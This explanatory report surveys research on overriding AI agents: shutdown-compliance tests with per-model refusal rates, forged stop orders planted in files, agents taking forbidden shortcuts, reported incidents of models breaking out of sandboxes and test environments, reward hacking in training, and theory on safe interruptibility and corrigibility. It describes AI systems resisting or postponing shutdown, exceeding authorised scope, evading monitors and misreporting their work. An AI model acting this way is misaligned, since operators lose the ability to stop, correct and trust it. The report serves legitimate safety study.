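In the harness, the model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check whether the request came from the operator. Biyani and colleagues counted postponing, refusing or issuing any further task command as non-compliance. The rates for each model, in percent, were as follows.

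| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 |

Most of these rates are low and far below those from Palisade's task, though no model complied in every test. A rate of 0.3% is negligible for one office assistant, but an operator who sent a stop order to 1,000 agents would expect about three to carry on. A model's rate on one kind of work also does not predict its rate on another. Qwen ignored about one order in a hundred on SWE-bench and more than one in ten on Terminal-Bench.

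In the developer conversations, the models together failed to comply with 1.4% of all requests, but Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain stop orders and Kimi with 7.4% of requests that cited a production failure. The three sources also differ in how the request reached the model and how the researchers scored the reply, so the gaps between columns reflect more than the difficulty of the work.

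Biyani and colleagues included the real conversations partly because models may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. They had two other models read the transcripts and estimate the probability that each came from an evaluation. Before the shutdown request, the average was 0.92 for SWE-bench and 0.97 for Terminal-Bench, but only 0.43 for SWE-chat. Adding the request raised the SWE-chat average to 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts from real use. This makes it less likely that non-compliance was low in SWE-chat only because the models suspected a test. However, the tested models may have relied on different cues than the judges did.

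The test covers less than its size suggests. It records one response to one request, so it does not show whether a repeated order would have worked or whether a model that agreed to stop would have stayed stopped. It also begins after the order has arrived, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending a stop order would score as fully compliant. Every task involves software. Within those limits, the range of tasks addresses much of Thorstad's complaint about relying on a single task, but his point about the absence of serious harm still applies.

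### Orders that conflict with the task

Biyani and colleagues used another model to label the reasons models gave for not stopping. In the developer conversations, 25.8% of the non-compliant responses put the task first and another 8.0% described it as nearly finished. On SWE-bench, 14.4% described the work as nearly finished, but more than half gave no reason. The reasons a model gives may not be what caused its behaviour. Still, these explanations resemble the reasoning that Rajamanoharan and Nanda found in Gemini.

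Comparing the different requests provides evidence that does not rely on the models' explanations. In all three sources, models failed to comply least often when the task was cancelled. In the developer conversations, the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. The cancellation message told the agent that nobody would use its changes, so it had little reason to finish them. On SWE-bench, models failed to comply most often with the token-budget warning. The warning ordered them to cease all activity, but in one response Kimi treated the budget limit as a deadline, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

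An operator could therefore withdraw the task in the same message as the order to stop. For example, the firm might write that it no longer needs the invoices paid today, instead of only telling the assistant to stop paying them. The evidence for this wording is suggestive at best, because the ranking of the requests changed in runs with a different setup, where the overseer's emergency halt had the lowest rate.

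A model may fail to comply even after an order has been confirmed as genuine. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the harness had verified the request. Kimi, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had completed a fix but not yet submitted it. An abrupt halt can leave work in a worse state than a short delay would, but an operator who sends an emergency stop has usually decided that the delay is the greater risk, and the model may not know why. In a milder type of failure, which made up 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in these conversations, the model agreed to stop without asking for more time, but then chose the action for postponing.

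Operators cannot count on a refusal when a model disobeys an order to stop. Only 17% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench were explicit refusals or postponements. In most of the others, the model issued its next command. Operators therefore have to check whether the agent has stopped acting.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that broke a standing restriction on where it could post results. The model can work on its own for very long periods, and in one evaluation it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. The contest's instructions asked participants to submit results publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox was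 supposed to prevent this, but the model kept trying for about an hour and succeeded. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

Earlier models had thus complied in this situation partly because they lacked persistence. OpenAI closed the public submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, so telling the model to stop at that point could not have withdrawn the information. Six later record entries cite the submission.

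### Orders that drop out of a long session

A model has to obey a stop order only once, when it reads the order, but it has to keep obeying a restriction. If the operator types at noon that the assistant may only read files, the model has to apply that instruction to every request it makes for the rest of the day, even though thousands of lines of invoices and spreadsheets may have followed it by then.

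At each step, the harness gives the language model the text of the session so far, and the noon order is one line in that text. The model has no other record of the order. The line may lose influence as newer material accumulates. If the session grows longer than the model can take in, the harness has to cut or summarise the older part, and a summary may omit the restriction. The model then cannot obey the order, even if it did so earlier, because the order is no longer in the text it receives.

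OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It trained the long-horizon model to remember them better, and reports that the resulting model stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often a forgotten instruction caused trouble or how much the training helped.

ShutdownMod does not measure this kind of forgetting, because the request is always the newest thing in the session. Its results do suggest that a long history alone does little to weaken a new order. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% for the earliest interruptions to 1.2% for the latest, but on Terminal-Bench it peaked near the middle and then fell, and in the developer conversations it stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%. Repeating a restriction from time to time may therefore be an easy way to keep it in force. None of these recorded sessions covers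 days or weeks of work, where OpenAI expects monitoring of single actions to fall short.

In addition to relying on better memory, OpenAI paused internal access to the model after the GitHub submission and similar incidents. In one of the similar incidents, the model had worked around a check to reach other contestants' private solutions and had openly described the purpose of its actions. OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows the whole session for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues.

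Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a few of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious circumvention. These are the company's own assessments, and the replay was small. The pause has a clear advantage over an order in the session text because it does not depend on the model's memory. The monitor can still miss a violation, as can any gate that relies on a judge.

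### Genuine orders and forged ones

The files that the office assistant reads may contain text that looks like an order, so the model can mistakenly ignore its operator or obey a stranger.

To separate this problem from unwillingness to stop, Biyani and colleagues let the models verify each request through a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that the harness can check. The instructions identified the trusted operator's key. Models could choose whether to ask for a check, and those that did received the result before they had to decide.

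They also ran the same six requests without the verification system, as plain text from an unidentified sender. Non-compliance was much higher for most models. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate was 47.5% without the system and 11.7% with it, Kimi's was 29.1% compared with 3.9%, and Fable 5's was 23.0% compared with zero. DeepSeek's rate on that benchmark was slightly lower without the system, at 6.7% compared with 8.5%. In 77% of the failures without the system, the model continued the task without objecting.

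The signature may not account for all of the improvement. The version with verification also identified the trusted operator in advance, gave the models a defined way to stop and included a reminder that they could check. Any of these could have made a stop order seem routine rather than like an intrusion. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of the remaining non-compliant responses called the request suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, and few used the check that would have shown whether the request was genuine. A firm that adopts signed orders would therefore do better to have the harness run the check automatically and give the model the result.

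Biyani and colleagues then tested the opposite error, stopping when the model should carry on. They planted the overseer's halt request in files and database results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks. These runs also had no verification system. The table compares the results with each model's response to genuine requests under the same conditions.

| Model | Genuine requests not obeyed | Planted requests obeyed |
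|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Gemini obeyed almost all stop requests, genuine or planted, while Qwen ignored every planted request and nearly half of the genuine ones. DeepSeek was the only model with fairly low error rates on both kinds. Each model received 32 planted requests, 20 of them in code files, so the exact order of the models is uncertain, but Gemini and Qwen show a clear trade-off between obeying genuine requests and ignoring planted ones. Training a model to obey more stop orders could therefore make it easier for outsiders to halt it, unless it can also tell who gave the order.

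A forged order to stop could harm the firm even though it sends no money. For example, a supplier's attachment could halt the assistant in the middle of a batch of payments. Forged text could also undo a restriction, such as a line in a file claiming that the operator has lifted the noon order. The operator can avoid the problem by acting outside the conversation, for instance by ending the process or removing the payment tool, because the model then has no message to authenticate.

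### Keeping to a narrower scope

Obeying a stop order and staying within a restriction are different abilities. Once an agent has stopped, it has nothing more to decide, but an agent that may only read files keeps working and must recognise at every step which actions the restriction covers. Small error rates therefore add up over long tasks. If a model stayed within its restriction at 99.9% of steps, and its errors were independent, it would complete 500 steps without a violation only about 61% of the time.

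In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested how well agents keep to rules of this type. They built seven office and computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Others involve a maintenance pause or a coming shutdown. The researchers ran ten models three times on each task under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%).

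That figure includes cases that were not disobedience, because the rules permitted the shortcut in two of the eight conditions. The published differences between conditions imply that 18 of the 86 cases came from those two. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts. The test had only seven tasks, so these results do not establish a general ranking of developers.

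Blocking the approved procedure had the largest effect. With a working procedure and a clear prohibition, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the procedure could no longer complete the task, they took it in 37 of 210. Vague rules also raised the rate, by 4.8 percentage points, but telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. When faced with the same budget shortfall and a blocked procedure, GPT-5.5 reported that it could not finish, while GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later.

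Ignorance of the rules explains little of this. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues judged that in 83 cases the records clearly showed the agent taking a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of them, the agent had tried the approved procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or another document stating the limit before taking the shortcut. The records do not show how well the agent understood what it opened.

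An override that narrows an agent's area tends to create this situation, because it removes the normal way to do the job but leaves the job in place. If the operator forbids payments but does not withdraw the instruction to pay suppliers, the assistant has an unfinished task and no permitted way to complete it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested remedies in a small follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most violations. With the procedure blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did stating the limit in the prompt or giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. An operator can easily overlook the last remedy, since it adds a permission to an order meant to take permissions away.

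Results for OpenAI's models show that a model can reliably stop when told to and still exceed the limits set on its actions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to comply with at most 0.3% of signed stop requests in ShutdownMod. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes another evaluation, run without the safeguards used in the released product, in which the same model went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it faced a difficult or impossible task. The tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a firm that had seen only the first result would have had no warning of the second. OpenAI reports a rate of 0% in the second evaluation for GPT-6 Astra, the successor it released in September 2026.

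The improvement did not carry over to the next version. In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI calls this a problem of "scope authorization". The model was also less honest about what it had and had not done. This makes the scope problem harder to correct, because an operator who relies on the model's own account may not learn that it has gone beyond what it was authorized to do.

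The reported problem was that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its scope, not that it refused to stop. The model could complete more challenging tasks without help than earlier models. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task meets friction, and said the new model had improved on laziness. A model that has learned to keep going when something blocks its way may treat an operator's restriction as one more obstacle. However, OpenAI has not published how often the model exceeded its scope, and Jain's remarks do not establish that greater persistence caused it to do so.

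OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then the company had also resumed training its most capable models after a pause, having first cut off their internet access.

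## What does a system learn from being interrupted or retrained?

If a system is still learning when its operator overrides it, it also learns from the override. A system that learns from rewards may earn less reward in situations where its operator tends to step in, so training can teach it to avoid them. Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm, and researchers have proved the answer for a few simple ones. Developers also override models by retraining them to do less. Retraining can weaken an unwanted tendency, but it sometimes creates new ones.

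### How interruptions change what a robot learns

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for a completed trip on a short route and 7 for one on a long route. Half the time, the operator forces the robot to turn back at a junction on the short route, perhaps because the road ahead is crowded, and the trip earns 0. The operator wants the robot to keep using the short route and to turn back when necessary.

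The robot keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After every step, it adjusts one estimate in the light of what happened. A standard algorithm called Q-learning uses the rule

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum covers every action a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Another standard algorithm, Sarsa, uses the rule

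Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

in which a′ is the action that the robot actually takes next.

For simplicity, let γ be 1, and suppose the robot has already learned that going on from the junction is worth 10 and turning back is worth 0. When it reaches the junction, Q-learning moves its estimate for the short route towards 10, the better of these values, even if the operator then turns the robot back. Sarsa moves the estimate towards 10 when the robot goes on and towards 0 when it turns back, so the estimate settles around 5. The long route is worth 7, so the Sarsa robot learns to take it and no longer meets the operator. With a learning rate of 0.1, four interruptions in a row are enough to reduce an estimate of 10 to about 6.6, which is below the value of the long route.

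Sarsa's estimate is accurate. If the operator turns the robot back on a fraction p of trips, the short route earns 10(1 − p) on average, which is less than 7 once p exceeds 30%. At p = 50%, the Q-learning robot keeps taking the short route and earns 5 when it could earn 7. The operator accepts this loss so that the robot does not learn to avoid the junction.

### Safe interruptibility

In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, gave a formal definition of a system that learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the system's own behaviour. Let π be the policy that the system has learned and σ the policy that it follows while interrupted, such as turning back. Let I be 1 when the operator calls for an interruption and 0 otherwise, and let θ be the probability that the call takes effect. The system then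 behaves according to

θI σ + (1 − θI) π

A system is safely interruptible if, for any pattern of calls and any σ, θ can rise towards 1 over time while π still approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions. Even if the system learned from a history full of interruptions, its own policy ends up suited to a future without them.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning meets this definition, provided that, among other conditions, the system can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. Standard Sarsa does not meet it, but a small change to the update rule fixes this. The modified rule draws a′ from the system's own policy instead of using the action the operator imposed. Under its own policy, the robot would almost always go on at the junction, so its estimate for the short route returns to about 10.

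The definition lets θ start below 1 because constant interruption can prevent learning. If the operator always turned the robot back at the junction, it would never learn what lay beyond. But θ is the chance that the button works when pressed, not how often the operator presses it, so while θ is below 1, the robot is learning with a stop button that sometimes fails.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that θ = 1 − c/√n is a sufficient schedule when paired with a matching schedule for exploration. Here θ is the probability that the button works, n is the number of visits to the current state, and c is a constant of at most 1. If c is 1, the button has a one-in-ten chance of failing on the hundredth visit and a one-in-a-hundred chance on the ten-thousandth. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but leaves less opportunity to explore. This trade-off applies to systems that keep learning while they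 work. An operator can avoid it by letting the robot finish learning before it goes into service, since the override can then work every time.

The guarantee also depends on what the robot records. If it logs the action it chose (going on) instead of the one it carried out (turning back), the zeros look like a result of going on. Q-learning then averages 10 and 0 as Sarsa did, and the robot learns to avoid the junction. Orseau and Armstrong's own example is a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. If the robot learns that this happens outdoors, it has a reason to stay inside.

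Safe interruptibility has a drawback when a stop is predictable, because a system that acts as if it will never be interrupted again has no reason to save its work first. Orseau and Armstrong mention a system that operators interrupt every night at 2 a.m. It ought to prepare for the stop without resisting it, which they suggest may need a completely different solution. The office assistant would also need to prepare for predictable stops so that it doesn't leave a batch of payments half finished.

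### Learning from someone else's interruptions

A system can also learn from interruptions to another system. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Each earns rewards for speed and loses some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, because it loses less reward from the small penalty than it did from Adam's braking. Adam's brakes still work, but he no longer dares to use them when he wants to slow down for snow.

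Making each car safely interruptible on its own does not solve this, because Bob's car treats Adam's braking as part of its surroundings. The same problem arises in a much simpler game, where two machines each get a reward of 1 when they choose the same action and 0 when they don't. If the operator forces the second machine to switch half the time, the first machine's usual action earns only 0.5 on average, and the first machine cannot tell that the operator is the cause.

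El Mhamdi and colleagues use a game of this kind to prove that independent Q-learners, which observe only their own actions, fail a version of safe interruptibility adapted to groups. This version requires that the machines keep exploring and that the probability of interruption not affect how an estimate changes, given the current estimates, state and action. Q-learners that observe every machine's actions can meet both requirements, but they have to estimate the value of every combination of actions. Ten machines with four actions each have more than a million combinations in every state.

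A simpler remedy is to tell every machine when any of them is interrupted, and to exclude those steps from their training data. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this works for independent Q-learners. But if an operator interrupts each of twenty machines on 5% of steps, independently of the others, the machines have to discard about 64% of all steps.

Dropping data can also mislead the learner. If an operator labels every trip that ends at a certain place as interrupted, and the robot discards those trips, the place will seem impossible to reach. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that an interruption depends on the current state and action, not on the outcome. Human operators often break this assumption by stepping in because of how things are turning out.

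### Learning to get past a supervisor

Interruption is one of several ways a system's action can differ from the one its policy chose. A shield may replace the action, or a supervisor may inspect the policy and block it from running. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares how several algorithms adapt to such changes.

In the main experiment, a program chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. In both places, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Completing the task properly scores 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw scores 1 and 3. Before the program acts in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw, the supervisor aborts the task and the program loses 3 points. To ensure exploration, 10% of the time the environment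 sends the program to the place it did not choose.

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the experiment, and the last row shows an honest policy for comparison.

| Algorithm | Place chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and repaired Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
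| Standard Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | reality | completes | completes | 1.8 |

Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa ignored the supervisor, so the supervisor caught them every time they reached reality. Standard Sarsa moved to the simulation, where the supervisor never intervened. Evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and keep those that score well overall, found a policy that behaved properly under inspection and exploited the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt consider the lowest-scoring programs arguably preferable because they make the scoring flaw obvious to the supervisor.

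Ignoring modifications is not always desirable. Langlois and Everitt also trained the algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, the program can disable an off switch that might stop it. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, because they ignored future changes to their actions, whether from an operator or from whisky. Standard Sarsa and evolution strategies took both kinds of change into account, so they avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can sometimes get a program to leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky by recording an operator's intervention as an altered action and the whisky's effect as part of the world.

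Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which a learner learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained filter on its actions. Similarly, a gate that relies on another model's judgement may become less reliable if the system trains against it for long enough. A gate that compares a payment with a fixed limit does not have this weakness.

### What carries over to language models

Neither the proofs nor the experiments involve language models. A language model has no table with an entry for every state and action, and developers rarely train one by Q-learning. They commonly use methods that sample many attempts at a task, score them, and make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether algorithms that search directly for a better policy could easily be made safely interruptible.

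With such a method, the delivery robot would come to favour the long route, because trips on it score 7 on average and trips on the short route score 5. This suggests, but does not prove, that a language-model agent could learn something similar. If a monitor halts some of its training sessions and those sessions score badly, training will discourage whatever tends to trigger the monitor. The agent might stop doing the forbidden thing, or it might do it in a way that the monitor misses.

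The numerical values inside a deployed model usually stay fixed during ordinary use. If the firm halts its office assistant ten times in a week, the underlying model is therefore the same afterwards. The halts can affect later models only if the developer trains them on records of those sessions.

A developer in that position could leave out the interrupted sessions, as El Mhamdi and colleagues do. But operators tend to halt an agent when it is doing something wrong, so this would remove many examples of behaviour that the next model should avoid. The developer could instead keep the sessions and reward the agent for stopping promptly, but too large a reward might teach it to provoke interruptions, or to stop whenever the work became difficult.

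### Retraining a model to do less

Developers can also try to build a restriction into the model itself. They can fine-tune it to refuse by training it on examples of declining a request. The office assistant would then be less likely to pay invoices, but it would still have the ability. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge or skill itself, for instance by training the model to give useless answers on one subject while preserving its answers on others.

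Neither method has proved very durable against further training. By 2025, researchers had repeatedly found that a small amount of additional fine-tuning could undo refusal training and restore much of the knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove. Even fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can weaken refusals. Leaving the material out of the original training data held up better, but a developer has to do this before training the model. It also doesn't stop a model from using information in a document, so an assistant with no knowledge of the firm's payment system could still learn about it from the manual.

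How much this matters depends on who can train the model. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers decides what further training it receives, whereas anyone with suitable equipment can retrain a model whose weights are public. A restriction may also fail to carry over from one version to the next, as with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Retraining is too slow for an urgent restriction, and the developer usually carries it out, not the firm using the model. It is more useful for changing what the assistant tends to do when an instruction is unclear or a gate fails.

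### Training that rewards crossing a boundary

Training can also weaken a restriction without the developer intending it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then examined how it had trained the model mainly responsible. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly searched for hidden files or grading code, inspected system settings and probed the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says may have contributed to what the model did later.

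In one case, an agent had to recreate a software package. It gained access to the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent had briefly questioned whether this was allowed. The reward depended on the submission, so these doubts didn't affect what training reinforced.

The effect is clearest on a task that the agent cannot solve legitimately. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts. All the legitimate ones score 0, and so do most attempts to get around a restriction, because the sandbox blocks them. If a single attempt gets through and scores 1, training makes only that attempt more likely. The agent can therefore become more likely to try to get around restrictions even when the sandbox blocks almost every violation, unless training penalizes blocked attempts.

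In early August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) suspected that training was key to what had gone wrong. He pointed to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method in which software automatically checks whether answers are correct and scores them. OpenAI later found that the behaviour increased during training, which fits his suspicion, but it did not show how the model would have behaved if training had never rewarded it.

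OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents had also increased during a training run. It believes this began as a side effect of training agents to work together. Those agents had communication tools, but in rare cases agents without them found their own ways to collaborate. Skills that OpenAI had taught for one setting thus appeared in another where it had not permitted them.

The company's response includes more training. It is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also developing training environments that teach agents to keep to their original permissions after they come across exposed credentials or persuasive messages from other agents. These measures address the problem in the 1,000 attempts because an agent that stops can now score more than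 0. How well they work will depend on whether the graders can recognise violations.

In the meantime, changing a model's harness and instructions can have a large effect. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions, even though the training that had produced the tendency was the same. This is encouraging for operators who control the harness, but a model's good behaviour in one product does not show that the tendency has gone.

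### Unexpected effects on obedience

Developers cannot always tell from training data what side effects it will have. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, November 2026) describes an automated search for small sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers that cause unrelated behaviour in models trained on them. One method starts with descriptions of possible datasets. A language model writes the examples, and the researchers' software fine-tunes a small model on them and tests the result. The next round starts with changes to the most promising descriptions.

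The search produced 6,575 datasets, typically with about 150 examples each. Each dataset raised the rate of one of eight behaviours, which included resisting shutdown. Although the search used a single small model, 72% of the datasets had the intended effect on all five other models that Ye and colleagues tried. Effects that AI auditors had failed to predict carried over less often. Of the datasets whose effect all three auditors missed, 53% produced it in every model.

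People also found the effects hard to predict. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read samples of the data and guessed which behaviour each dataset would cause. They were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 86%, partly by answering "resisting shutdown" when it missed the behaviour the search was targeting.

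That answer was often correct because 67% of the datasets in this part of the study increased shutdown resistance, even though Ye and colleagues had selected only one in eight for that purpose. Their explanation is fairly mild. Before fine-tuning, the small model often answered questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and afterwards it was more willing to engage with them. The researchers also tested single replies, not agents with a process to keep running. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained the model on the same data again.

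The search was looking for such datasets, so the number it found does not show how often ordinary training data has similar effects. Ye and colleagues do cite an accidental case, in which Anthropic discovered after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest. A developer that relies on a model to obey stop orders therefore has reason to retest whether it does after every round of training, even training unrelated to stopping.

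Training meant to protect the operator's authority may also have side effects. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote them after its context, the text it was working from, had been reset, but it never ran them and sent no email. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI suggested that the behaviour "might be rooted in interventions involved in training models to resist prompt injections". A prompt injection is a forged instruction hidden in material that a model reads. OpenAI added that it was uncertain about the cause, and the quoted passage does not explain how such training could have led to the scripts.

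Developers cannot simply give up this kind of training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely followed forged instructions given directly in chat, but that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. An AI office assistant receives most of its material that way. But training it to distrust instructions more generally could make it distrust its own operator's instructions too.

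## Would a system that pursues a goal have reason to accept an override?

Researchers have also asked, in theory, whether a system that chooses its actions by how well they serve a goal has any reason to let its operator stop or restrict it. They usually model such a system as an agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. Language models fit this description only loosely, so the results describe where consistent pursuit of a goal leads and don't predict how a particular model will behave.

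### Why staying in operation helps with almost any goal

Suppose the office assistant's only goal is to get as many valid invoices paid as possible. If the operator stops it at noon, it pays none in the afternoon. Preventing the stop would therefore serve its goal, if that took little time or effort. The assistant would have this reason even if it had no fear of death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot sent for coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Conitzer, 2026, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*).

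*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies the same reasoning to retraining. An agent expects to achieve less of its current goal if its programmers later give it a different one, so it has a reason to prevent the change, even if it knows they meant it to have the new goal from the start.

An incentive to avoid being stopped makes no difference in simple programs, which stop when someone ends the process. It matters once a system can foresee a stop and influence it, for example by disabling the switch, misleading the operator or creating another agent that has no switch.

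### What a corrigible agent would do

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite this incentive. They give four criteria:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
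- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop it, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

An assistant that stops at noon after handing its invoices to a second agent with no off switch would fail the last criterion.

Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no incentive to mislead its programmers, rather than one whose utility function penalises deception and tampering. They argue that an agent with such a penalty would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would search for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

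They study the problem in its simplest form, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button and pursue its normal goal otherwise. It should have no reason to prevent the press or cause it, and should create other agents only if they obey the button too. An agent that gained from being shut down would be dangerous because it might do harm to get its programmers to press the button.

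It is difficult to decide how much to reward the agent for shutting down. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 from carrying on, and the operator has a 50% chance of pressing the shutdown button. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but doing either reduces the utility of carrying on to 9 and leaves the utility of shutting down unchanged. The agent's expected utility is then as follows.

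| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent leaves the button alone only when the reward roughly matches the value of carrying on. That value changes as the agent works, so a reward that was set correctly at first may later be wrong.

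### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed a way to keep the two values equal. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI could respond by taking control of the explosives or the person, unless it was indifferent to the explosion.

In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent has a normal utility function U_N and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, it receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a compensation that depends on its earlier action a:

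f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

The compensation replaces the utility the agent expected from U_S with the utility it would have expected if no one had pressed the button. Its expected utility is therefore E[U_N | no press; a] whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up any expected utility to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when told to, because by then the compensation is fixed and only U_S depends on what it does next.

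This solution has two serious flaws. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy building machinery and could, with a little extra effort, make the machines stop when someone presses the agent's button. It won't do so, because the compensation fully offsets any penalty U_S gives for machines that keep running.

The agent also has a reason to get itself shut down after bad luck. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility is 5. It could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected utility, which is calculated assuming no press, rises to 10. If the agent could not reach the button, it might commit itself to destructive behaviour after bad luck so that people would press the button.

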